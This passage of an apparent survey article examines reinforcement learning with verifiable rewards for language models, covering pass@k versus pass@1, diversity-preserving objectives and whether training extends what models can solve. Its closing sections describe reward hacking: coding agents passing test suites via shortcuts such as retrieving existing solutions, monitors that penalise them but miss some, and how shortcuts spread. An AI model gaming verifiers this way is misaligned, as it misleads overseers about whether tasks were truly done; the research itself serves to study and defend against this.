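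The theorem depends on the strategies being shared. If the model in the example learned to recognize which strategy a problem needs, both measures would reach 100%. Real models can do this to some extent, so the theorem describes a tendency for one measure to fall as training raises the other, rather than a fixed trade-off.

*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) reports that optimizing pass@k can reduce pass@1 in practice. It cites Barakat and colleagues (2026), who showed that this can happen because the gradients from different problems conflict.

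Experiments on selecting training problems give some indirect support for shifting effort to harder ones. Liu, Qian and Chen selected problems that a model failed on its first attempt but solved at least once in eight more attempts, then fine-tuned the model on one correct solution to each. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, from 55.4% to 70.7%. Training on the same number of solutions drawn at random from all the problems the model had solved gave 69.1%, and training on solutions to problems it had solved on the first attempt gave 61.3%.

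Across three models and two sets of questions, the advantage over random selection averaged 1.6 points, and only one of the six differences was statistically significant. The benefit came from problems that the model failed at first but solved within a few extra attempts. Problems that took more attempts gave no net benefit. This is a reason not to use a very large k when the aim is single-attempt accuracy. With multiple-choice questions, though, some of the late successes were probably lucky guesses, which make poor training examples.

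*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) proposes A-GRAE, a method that moves from easy to hard problems as the model's average reward rises. It also reduces the advantage of correct attempts early in training and restores it later. In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reducing that advantage encouraged exploration but made late training prone to collapse, according to 机器之心's *你的模型越训越「不敢想」* (2026), a Chinese press report on the work. No fixed preference for easy or hard problems was best on every test. Adding A-GRAE to DAPO raised pass@k on AIME 2025, averaged over values of k from 1 to 256, from 52.2% to 53.3%, but a gain of about one point on 30 problems is not much evidence.

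### Four kinds of error

Pass@k doesn't distinguish a model that makes many different mistakes from one that keeps making the same mistake. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, splits a model's single-attempt error rate into four parts, according to what would remove the error:

| Part of the error rate | Effect of GRPO |
|---|---|
| Errors that sampling at a lower temperature removes | Falls |
| Errors that a majority vote over many attempts removes | Falls |
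| Errors where the correct answer appears, but a wrong answer is more common | Grows |
| Errors where the correct answer never appears | No change |

Almost all of GRPO's gains came from removing errors that a lower temperature or majority voting would also have removed. When the model's most common answer to a problem was wrong, GRPO made that answer more common and the correct one rarer.

Fan traces this to the objective. Let q(a) be the probability that an attempt ends in answer a. Then

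pass@1 = ½ × Brier score + ½ × Σ q(a)²

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting, where it measures how close stated probabilities are to what happened. This identity uses the version in which higher is better, 2 × q(correct) − Σ q(a)², where q(a) is the probability that the model gives answer a. A model that always answers correctly scores 1. The sum of squares is the probability that two attempts give the same answer, right or wrong, so it measures how concentrated the model's answers are.

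Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.3 each. The sum of the squared probabilities is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34, and half of it is 0.17. The Brier score is 0.80 − 0.34 = 0.46, and half of it is 0.23. The two halves add up to 0.40, the pass rate.

The effect of each half is easier to see when a wrong answer leads. With probabilities of 0.2 for the correct answer and 0.5 and 0.3 for two wrong ones, a policy-gradient step of size 1 changes the logits as follows:

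| Answer | Probability | Change from the Brier half | Change from the concentration half | Total, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2 | +0.196 | −0.036 | +0.16 |
| Common wrong answer | 0.5 | −0.160 | +0.060 | −0.10 |
| Rarer wrong answer | 0.3 | −0.036 | −0.024 | −0.06 |

Together, the two halves lower the probability of the common wrong answer. The concentration half raises it and lowers the probability of the correct answer, as Fan argues, but the Brier half outweighs this effect. The most common wrong answer always loses probability when each answer has its own logit and the updates are small and exact. The identity alone therefore cannot explain why wrong majorities grew under GRPO. Shared parameters may explain it, if a model that learns to concentrate probability on its most common answer where that answer is right also does so on other problems.

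### Rewarding a good forecast

Fan proposes treating the distribution of sampled answers as a forecast of the correct answer. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. An objective that keeps only the Brier half no longer rewards concentration for its own sake.

A small change to the reward is enough to train a model on the Brier score. For models that choose among listed options, *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave the option it chose. The expected policy gradient is then exactly half the gradient that improves the Brier score. In the last example, the correct answer would earn 0.8, the common wrong answer −0.5 and the rarer one −0.3.

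For mathematics problems, this probability could be estimated by the share of other attempts in the group that give the same answer. An all-fail group would then produce a signal. For example, if five of eight attempts give the wrong answer 12 and three give the wrong answer 15, each of the five gets an advantage of −0.11 and each of the three gets +0.18. Like NGRPO's penalty, this update does not indicate the right answer, and it also makes the rarer mistake more likely.

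*SanSi* (2026) tested a reward of this kind on another model that chooses among options. In three runs, accuracy was 71.6% to 71.7%, about the same as with supervised training. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.076, compared with 0.093 for supervised training. This supports the claim that the reward improves confidence estimates, but it doesn't show whether the reward works better than a plain pass-or-fail reward or improves pass@k in mathematics.

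The Brier score also depends on final answers, not on the methods used to reach them. If a problem has one correct answer and a model can derive it in five ways, losing four of them leaves the score unchanged.

### Extra credit for underused correct approaches

Protecting different correct methods requires a reward that distinguishes between them. *F-GRPO* (2026) explains that rare methods are most at a disadvantage in groups of moderate size. Very small groups often contain only correct answers or only wrong ones and so cause no update, while very large groups usually include the rare method. Moderate groups often cause an update but leave the rare method out. If the model uses a common correct method A with probability 0.3, a rare correct method B with probability 0.1, and gives a wrong answer C with probability 0.6, then the group causes an update without including B in 36% of groups of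 two, 52% of groups of four, 41% of groups of eight and 3% of groups of 32.

On AIME 2025, GRPO had a higher pass@1 with groups of eight than with groups of two, but a lower pass@256. *F-GRPO* proposes a modified version that restored pass@256 with groups of eight.

*G²RPO*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, gives extra credit to correct approaches that the model currently underuses. A balancing term keeps the pressure against wrong answers close to its usual level. The three-answer example shows how such a rule can work, though the weights here are only illustrative. Shifting some of A's credit to B changes the result of one training step, while the push against C stays the same:

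| Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Ratio of A to B after the step | Pass rate after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 49.6% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 48.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 48.1% |

Tripling B's advantage relative to A's only stops A from pulling further ahead. For B to catch up, its advantage must be larger still. Favoring B in this way slows progress, because the same push on a less likely answer moves less probability. After one step, the pass rate is 0.8 points lower in the middle row than under ordinary training, and 1.5 points lower in the bottom row. This loss is not necessarily permanent, since the pass rate can still rise to 100% later.

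Deciding which approach an attempt used is the harder practical problem. A program can do this for arithmetic puzzles, where each solution is a distinct expression. Comparing two proofs of the same theorem may require another language model, whose mistakes would then affect the reward.

Some methods reward each attempt for differing from the others in its group, without naming approaches. GRPO weakens such a bonus because an unusual attempt also raises the bonuses of the other attempts, and so raises the mean that GRPO subtracts. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculates that a bonus based on pairs of attempts keeps three sevenths of its intended weight in groups of eight, a third in groups of four and none in groups of two. In a group of two, each attempt differs from the other by the same amount, so both get the same bonus and subtracting the mean cancels it.

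The lost weight can remove much of the intended variety. The paper analyses a reward whose optimum is a chosen target distribution. If the target gives three answers 50%, 30% and 20%, the paper's formula implies that GRPO would settle at 72%, 26% and 2% with groups of eight, and at 80%, 20% and 0% with groups of four. A corrected update, Team-GRPO, reaches the target. Raising the bonus to make up for the lost weight is simpler but cannot help in groups of two.

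### Matching a target distribution

Another family of methods sets a target probability for each attempt and trains the policy to match it. Li and Li (2026), in *LAD*, derive their target from the advantages:

target probability ∝ old probability × e^(A/η)

Here A is the advantage, and η controls how strongly the target favours better attempts. Their method, learning advantage distributions (LAD), minimizes a measure of distance between the policy and this target. One version uses the Hellinger distance, for which the push on an attempt is proportional to

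√( e^(A/η) / r ) − 1

where r is the ratio of the attempt's new probability to its old one. In a group of eight with two passes, each pass has an advantage of 1.73. With η at 1, its push starts at 1.37, falls to 0.37 when the attempt has become three times as likely, and reaches zero at 5.6 times. A fail starts at −0.25, and its push reaches zero when the attempt is 0.56 times as likely as before. PPO's clipping instead leaves the push at full strength up to a fixed limit and then removes it.

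LAD's target, like the optimum under a KL penalty, leaves the probability ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged, so it does not favour rare ones. Li and Li show that maximizing reward with a limit on distance from the old policy has the same optimum. If LAD preserves more variety, it must do so by approaching that optimum more closely.

A test with 50 slot machines supports this. The advantages had three separate peaks, all machines started out equally likely to be chosen, and GRPO had a KL penalty that gave it the same optimum as LAD. After 4,000 steps, LAD's policy had all three peaks, while GRPO's had concentrated on one machine. However, the policy used for sampling changed only twice during the test, far less often than when training language models.

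On language models, Li and Li compared LAD with GRPO, with Clip-Cov, and with FlowRL, another distribution-matching method:

| | GRPO | Clip-Cov | FlowRL | LAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six mathematics sets, pass@1 | 37.3% | 38.3% | 37.3% | 40.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | 32.5% | 32.1% | 33.2% | 33.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, pass@16 | 51.3% | 52.0% | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| HumanEval+, pass@1 | 80.9% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
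| HumanEval+, pass@16 | 93.3% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 95.7% |

LAD had the highest pass@1 in every comparison, so variety did not visibly reduce single-attempt accuracy. Its gains over GRPO in pass@16 are modest. On HumanEval+, a set of about 160 short programming tasks, the gain is four tasks, and on LiveCodeBench, Clip-Cov did equally well. In mathematics, the average gain in pass@1 was 4.2 points on the three smallest sets, which have 30 to 40 problems each, and 1.4 points on the other three. FlowRL did no better than GRPO in mathematics, so matching a distribution does not guarantee an improvement.

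*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a matching term to GRPO's objective and calls the combination DMPO. Each attempt in a group gets a target share proportional to e^(reward/α). If α is 1 and two of eight attempts pass, each pass has a target of 24% and each fail a target of 9%. The added term penalizes the squared difference between these targets and the policy's own shares.

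DMPO computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token, because the probability of a whole attempt depends heavily on its length. Two attempts of 1,000 tokens that average −0.2 and −0.4 per token differ in probability by a factor of e^200, but their shares differ by a factor of only 1.2. DMPO therefore evens out the model's per-token confidence across its successful attempts, which is only loosely related to how often it produces them. It also cannot set a target for a solution that no attempt in the group contains.

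Li, Li and colleagues tested DMPO on optimization problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, where almost any attempt can be improved. They scored each solution by how close it came to a strong reference solution. DMPO averaged 43.9% on problems given as text, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems given as images, compared with 38.4%. Mathematics scores rose by 2.0%. The matching term therefore did not reduce solution quality or accuracy, but these scores do not measure pass@k.

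The training target can draw on more than rewards. In *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) steer the policy towards a higher-temperature version of itself to keep its entropy up, and report scores about 20% above GRPO's on average. Entropy held steady when they sampled attempts normally but weighted them as if they came from the higher-temperature policy. It collapsed when they sampled at the higher temperature and weighted the attempts back to normal. The objective evidently mattered more than the chance of drawing unusual attempts.

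LAD's gains in both pass@1 and pass@16 are compatible with a trade-off between the two. Ordinary GRPO can lose correct answers through sampling noise without gaining any accuracy, and a better method can recover them without reducing accuracy. Once a policy has reached the best attainable combination of pass@1 and pass@k, further variety lowers accuracy. In the example with two strategies, reducing use of the more successful one from 80% to 55% raises pass@8 by three points and lowers pass@1 by 15 points.

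## Whether training finds solutions the starting model could not

Training can make a model more accurate just by having it produce more reliably the solutions it already found occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR does more than this. If it does not, the starting model will limit what training can achieve, however much computation developers use.

### When the starting model overtakes the trained one

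Yue and colleagues started the debate in April 2025 by giving models hundreds of attempts at each problem, before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used public models that other developers had trained with GRPO, starting from Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B. Each starting model and its trained version got the same prompts, with no worked examples, and the same sampling settings.

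The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts per problem. Even when a trained model led by nearly 30% with few attempts, its lead eventually disappeared as the number of attempts grew. The pattern was the same in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

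The pass rates of individual problems explain why the curves cross. After training, more Minerva problems had pass rates near 100% and fewer had pass rates of 10% or 20%, which raised average accuracy. But there were also more problems that the model never solved. On AIME 2024, the starting model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained models on 2,000 competition problems with PPO, GRPO, DAPO and three other algorithms, then subtracted each trained model's pass@1 from the starting model's pass@256. On 821 similar problems, the gap ranged from 42.6 to 43.9 points, so training could still improve accuracy a lot just by making correct solutions the starting model already finds more likely. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the starting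 model still scored higher at large k. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 made pass@128 much worse.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its starting model at every k, so the size of the network was not the limit. The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven, though, because the distilled model learned from a much larger model that had itself been trained by reinforcement learning.

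### Lucky answers and the choice of k

Lucky guesses might also explain why the curves cross. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1024 of 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems with a pass rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the starting model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The counts on AIME 2024 were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case.

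So luck seems to have helped both models about equally. The samples are small, but the curves also crossed in programming, where guessing rarely works. RLVR may still improve the quality of reasoning in ways that pass@k does not measure. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that assessed the reasoning as well as the answer and reached more favourable conclusions about RLVR.

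The sampling settings may have put the trained models at a disadvantage. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. In a choice between two tokens, these settings normally remove the less likely one once the model gives the other a probability above about 85%. Trained models give one token that much probability more often, so the settings remove more of their alternatives. This probably explains only part of the result. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k rose slightly but stayed below the starting model's.

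The choice of k decides which gains and losses are visible:

| Change in pass rate | Change in pass@128 |
|---|---|
| 50% to 5% | 100% to 99.9% |
| 2% to 0.2% | 92% to 23% |
| 0.01% to 1% | 1% to 72% |

The pass rate falls tenfold in both of the first two rows, but pass@128 drops noticeably only in the second. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) accordingly attributes the loss of coverage to problems that the starting model could solve only unreliably. In the last row, the model would seem to have learned to solve a new problem, but the starting model would also have solved it once in 10,000 attempts. Whether a problem counts as newly solved therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed, which must be stated.

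### Longer training and a little teaching

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let a model surpass its starting point. Later in 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues reported in a study called ProRL that prolonged reinforcement learning did extend what a model could solve. ProRL's run would have been about 2,100 steps, since Khatri and colleagues described their own 7,400-step run as 3.5 times as long. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, ProRL's gains came on less familiar tasks, which the starting model did badly. Sun and colleagues (2026) likewise reported new strategies on extremely hard tasks. On familiar mathematics, by contrast, Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 kept falling with longer training, even as pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%.

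Cai and colleagues got better results on mathematics in June 2026, with some outside help. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, which shows which problems it solves rarely or never.
2. A stronger model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the model trains on them.
3. GRPO continues on problems that are hard for the model, with enough solvable ones among them to provide passes.

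After three rounds, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 was 9.8 points higher than for the five starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had left unsolved in total, but failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

These figures may be unreliable. One of the five models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reportedly began with 86 unsolved problems, but its pass@256 scores imply only 53. Some starting scores also look too low. Within 256 attempts, Qwen2.5-7B solved 40% of AIME 2024, the newer Qwen3-8B 23%, and a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 only 17%. One would expect the reverse order, so the newer models may often have reached the output length limit before finishing or given answers in the wrong format. If so, part of the improvement came from learning to finish answers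 within the limit or format them correctly.

Reinforcement learning did not achieve the gain alone, because the model also trained on the teacher's solutions. Cai and colleagues did not test a model trained only on those solutions, so the contribution of each stage is unknown. The curriculum also did not always beat ordinary RLVR. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, while the curriculum reached 33.3%.

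### What changes inside an answer

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 support the view that training mostly brings out existing abilities. One of them, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September), is the source of the 29 school word problems that the starting model could already solve within 64 attempts. The starting model's average pass rate on these problems was 23.5%, so the result shows that training made occasional successes reliable. It has little bearing on problems with a pass rate near zero.

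The same researchers found that much of the early gain came from formatting. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, training strengthened internal features associated with step breaks, mathematical notation and other formatting. Adding these features to the starting model's internal activity, without any training, raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. The share of answers that were correct in any format changed much less.

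Training for 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised the share of answers that were correct, regardless of format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. A short run can therefore make RLVR's effects look more superficial than they are.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharpening, or making a model's likely answers likelier, could account for the gains from reinforcement learning. They used power sampling, which favours answers that are already likely under the model and requires no further training. On MATH-500, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain in three pairs of models. On AIME problems, it did no better than always choosing the most likely token. Sharpening is therefore not enough on hard problems, where the verifier's information about which answers are correct also matters.

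They then sampled answers from the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These replacements made up only about 4% of the tokens, yet they recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in pass@1 on 120 AIME problems.

Four percent of each of these answers is still about 250 tokens. The first of these tokens was always "Alright", and forcing the starting model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain by itself. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the changes were to ordinary wording, and only about 3% were openings, pauses such as "Wait" and similar signs of reflection. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on choosing the right token for the context.

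The combination also did well with many attempts:

| | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@256 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.3% | 61.6% | 19.8% | 68.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 61.4% | 28.3% | 66.8% |
| Combination | 19.0% | 67.5% | 27.2% | 72.5% |

With 256 attempts per problem, the starting and trained models solved about the same number of problems, in line with Yue and colleagues' results. But combining the two models solved more problems than either did alone. Training had evidently taught the model useful choices, but their benefit over many attempts disappeared as the model's answers became less varied. The combination's lead over the trained 4-billion-parameter model is statistically significant, but its lead over the starting model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues caution that the result does not prove that training created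 new solutions. The combination also requires running both models at every token.

One argument for pure sharpening is weaker because a few choices matter so much. Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability per token, to measure how predictable the trained model's answers were to the starting model. The answers were relatively predictable, so Yue and colleagues concluded that the starting model could have written them. But an average over a long answer hides steps that are unlikely but decisive. If the starting model gives every token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. Lowering the probability of one crucial token to 0.001 raises the perplexity to only 1.26 but makes the answer 800 times less likely.

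### Gains hidden by forgetting

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, from November 2026, offers an explanation that would reconcile the two sides. Primacy bias is a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. The paper argues that RLVR changes a model only slightly, so the model improves where its existing representations work and improves slowly elsewhere. Concentrated training on hard problems can overcome this, but the model then forgets how to solve others. This forgetting hides the gains on familiar mathematics, while coverage rises on unfamiliar tasks because there is little to forget.

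The evidence that RLVR makes small changes is fairly good. When changes to a network's parameters are very small, their effects on its output simply add up. The researchers used that assumption to predict how trained models would behave, then compared the predictions with the models' actual behaviour. The KL divergence between predicted and actual behaviour was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained on worked solutions. However, these models came from different developers and used different data, so the training method was not the only difference.

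To study forgetting, the researchers first used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, which it had seen in very unequal numbers. GRPO training on the rare digits raised pass@k at first and later lowered it, as the network got worse at the common ones. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different parts of the MATH training set. Pass@128 after 512 steps was:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
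|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage much better than training on all problems or only easy ones, but barely extended it. The gain on MATH-500 was one problem, and each setting was run only once. With Llama-3.2-3B, training on hard problems again worked better, but coverage fell below the starting model's on two of the three sets.

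The main evidence for hidden gains comes from problems the starting model failed on every attempt. As training on hard problems continued to 2,048 steps, the model solved steadily more of these previously failed problems, even while its overall pass@128 declined. Chance explains some of this, because the starting model would also have solved a few of them in a second set of attempts. But chance does not explain the steady rise, or why training on the full set of problems produced no comparable gain.

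The paper's account of what the model forgot is less convincing. The paper describes a loss on easy problems, and average accuracy on MATH-500 did fall. But an easy problem's pass rate can fall from 50% to 5% while barely changing pass@128. The lost coverage must therefore have come mostly from problems the starting model rarely solved, unless training made some easy problems almost impossible. A loss on rarely solved problems fits the diagnosis in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* better.

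The experiments also do not show that small changes to the model cause the slow progress on hard problems. Groups in which every attempt fails, and the resulting Matthew effect, would slow progress too, whatever the state of the model's representations. The paper reports smaller gradients on harder problems, which a shortage of successful attempts would produce. Its language models were trained only on mathematics, so its explanation of gains on unfamiliar tasks remains a conjecture.

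### Predicting gains from component skills

An experiment with invented tasks comes closer to testing that conjecture. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum, so 8 becomes 1. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including both F and G.

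Qu gave the models different supervised training and then applied the same 150 GRPO updates to each. Pass@64 on 150 new problems, before and after reinforcement learning, was:

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
| F, then 300 combined problems | 3% to 38% | 2% to 24% | 9% to 55% |
| F and G separately | 0% to 0% | 0% to 50% | 0% to 0% |
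| F and G, then 100 combined problems | 18% to 48% | 63% to 99% | 7% to 32% |
| F and G, then 300 combined problems | 89% to 100% | 99% to 100% | 53% to 97% |

These results rule out the strongest form of the sharpening view, that RLVR never adds to the problems a model can solve within a fixed number of attempts. Gemma had mastered F and G separately but failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems. After reinforcement learning, it solved half of those problems. Beforehand, it had solved only 6 of the 2,000 training problems even once in 64 attempts at each, but those few successes were apparently enough to start the learning that carried over to the rest.

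The two Qwen models also performed each operation almost perfectly, yet they learned nothing from reinforcement learning until they had seen some combined problems. Component skills alone therefore did not predict success. Measurements of those skills could also mislead, because models that had met G only in combined problems scored close to zero on G alone but still improved with reinforcement learning. Whether a model ever produced a complete solution during training predicted success better. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that also measuring component skills improves the prediction.

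Two other studies that Qu discusses are consistent with this. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models functions f and g separately and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them the combination f(g(x)). Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through their original training, and performance improved at high k as well as at k = 1. When they first trained the models on worked solutions, reinforcement learning tended to sharpen instead. The same algorithm can therefore widen or narrow coverage, depending on the starting model.

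### What a plateau in the reward means

Rewards in a training run usually level off, which can look as if the model has reached its limit. A plateau in the reward, however, concerns the average pass rate, and coverage can rise or fall while that average stays the same. Khatri and colleagues made the largest public study of such plateaus in October 2025, spending more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They measured the average pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted the curve

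R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here C is the computation spent so far, R₀ is the initial pass rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. When C is three times M, the model has made 75% of its eventual gain if B is 1 and 90% if B is 2.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000 closely. They also compared how different choices affected the curve:

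| Changed the ceiling | Mainly changed the speed |
|---|---|
| Limiting updates with GSPO or CISPO instead of DAPO's clipping | Dividing advantages by the standard deviation |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Averaging the loss by token, attempt or problem |
| Batch size | The selection and order of problems |
| Model size | Generating new attempts while training continues |

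Developers usually generate attempts with one program and train with another, and the two calculate slightly different token probabilities. This distorts the ratio that PPO and GRPO use to limit updates. Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Both runs began with the same model, so the lower ceiling was due to the training software rather than the model.

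A model whose success rate levels off at 61% may still be able to solve the problems it gets wrong in the other 39% of attempts. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, trained models' pass@1 was more than 40 points below their starting models' pass@256. A plateau may come from the training recipe, a loss of entropy or a shortage of useful groups. Khatri and colleagues' curve predicts where a run will level off if the recipe stays the same, but it does not show whether the model is solving new problems.

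### Larger models

Most of these experiments used open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, and many used only short training runs on mathematics. Reinforcement learning also works on larger models. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained an open model with 120 billion parameters on five kinds of professional task, using no worked solutions. Its scores on the twelve main benchmarks rose by 4.5 to 13.8 points. Its score on the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 rose from 86.9% to 92.1%, so training helped even where the starting model was already strong.

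Mehta and Chen also looked at tasks that the model solved only after training, and compared its behaviour on them before and after. In simulated office work, for example, the trained model more often looked for the relevant information before acting. The share of tasks in which it never opened the inbox or the chat program fell from 74.3% to 41.2%. The starting model already looked for information first in some tasks, which is compatible with sharpening. But the main comparisons used between one and ten attempts per task, too few to show whether the starting model could have solved the newly solved tasks with more attempts.

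There is even less evidence about the leading systems. Khatri and colleagues report that the computation spent on reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. Leading systems of 2026 have proved open mathematical conjectures, but their developers have not published how they trained them. A new proof cannot have been in the training data, so these systems can go beyond the solutions people have written down. It is less clear how much of that ability comes from reinforcement learning, from the starting model or from extensive search when the system is used. Separating these would require giving the starting and trained models the same tools and the same large number of attempts, and no developer has published such a comparison for a system of this kind.

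## Side effects of wider search: verifier errors and unreadable reasoning

A wider search can find solutions that the starting model almost never wrote, but it can also find answers that pass the verifier without solving the problem. Training makes those answers more likely, because a pass gets the same reward however the model reached it. This is called reward hacking. The model's reasoning can also become harder to read, since the verifier does not grade it.

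### How a flawed shortcut spreads

Suppose 99% of a model's attempts are honest and pass 20% of the time, while the other 1% use a shortcut that always passes and never solves the problem. The mean reward is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.208. If we don't divide by the standard deviation, the shortcut has an advantage of +0.792, and honest attempts have an average advantage of −0.008.

The shortcut has little influence at first because only 7.7% of groups of eight contain it. If the policy chooses only between the two approaches, exact policy-gradient updates with a step size of 1 raise the shortcut from 1% to 2% of attempts in about 33 steps, but from 10% to 50% in only nine. A run can therefore look normal for a long time before the shortcut takes over.

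Some of the methods that help a model explore also help it find the shortcut. A group of 64 attempts contains it 47% of the time. If legitimate attempts at a problem never pass, a single shortcut gets the largest possible advantage, and dynamic sampling keeps a group it would otherwise have dropped. *Kevin* (2025), on a model trained to write code for graphics processors, reports this problem with small starting models. When the model could not write correct code, shortcuts were probably the only attempts that earned a reward. The developers switched to a stronger starting model, which still found shortcuts, and then tightened the checks.

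### Shortcuts measured during training

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team trained coding agents to fix real software bugs, with a test suite as the verifier. After closing the leaks they knew of, the researchers looked for seven kinds of suspicious behavior in the agents' attempts. For five of the seven, attempts showing the behavior passed less often than the 60% average, so the reward gave those behaviors no obvious advantage. Agents retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but those attempts passed 72% of the time. The comparison is rough, because agents may resort to some behaviors mainly on harder tasks.

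The team then trained the model with and without a monitor that examines each attempt's commands, file edits and network use, and penalizes suspicious patterns. The averages over three sets of software bugs were:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts flagged for a shortcut | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed, with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
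| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The unmonitored model scored almost 8 points higher than the monitored one on the test suite alone. Its rate of clean passes, those in which the monitor found no shortcut, fell sharply late in training, while its total pass rate could stay high. The same monitor was used to penalize shortcuts and to measure clean passes, so a pass that used a shortcut it missed still counted as clean. To limit this problem, the team had another agent periodically review recent attempts and added the new shortcuts it found to the monitor's list.

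The problem also occurs outside Qwen's models. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that three kinds of shortcut occurred at rates between 1.9% and 20.5% before defenses were added.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured how quickly shortcuts spread in 325 GRPO runs, in which small Qwen3 models solved programming problems with planted loopholes. For each run, it recorded the first step at which half of the attempts were hacks. Sampling more attempts per problem made that step come earlier, as expected from the arithmetic. Starting with easy problems did too, possibly because the hard problems then came late in training and had few honest solutions to compete with the shortcut. The initial rate of hacking did not reliably predict when a model would reach the halfway point, and some models that began with more hacking took longer.

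They also built a simulator from a few small runs and used it to choose four orderings of the problems. In real training, these orderings delayed the halfway point by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones, and the models wrote slightly more correct code before reaching it. The delay helps developers who stop training in time, but it does not close the loophole.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

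The optimum under a KL penalty preserves the starting odds between equally rewarded answers, so it also preserves the share of passes that are false. In the example, the shortcut accounts for 0.01 / 0.208 = 4.8% of passes. If the model could learn to avoid honest attempts that fail, about 95% of its answers would be correct under a weak penalty.

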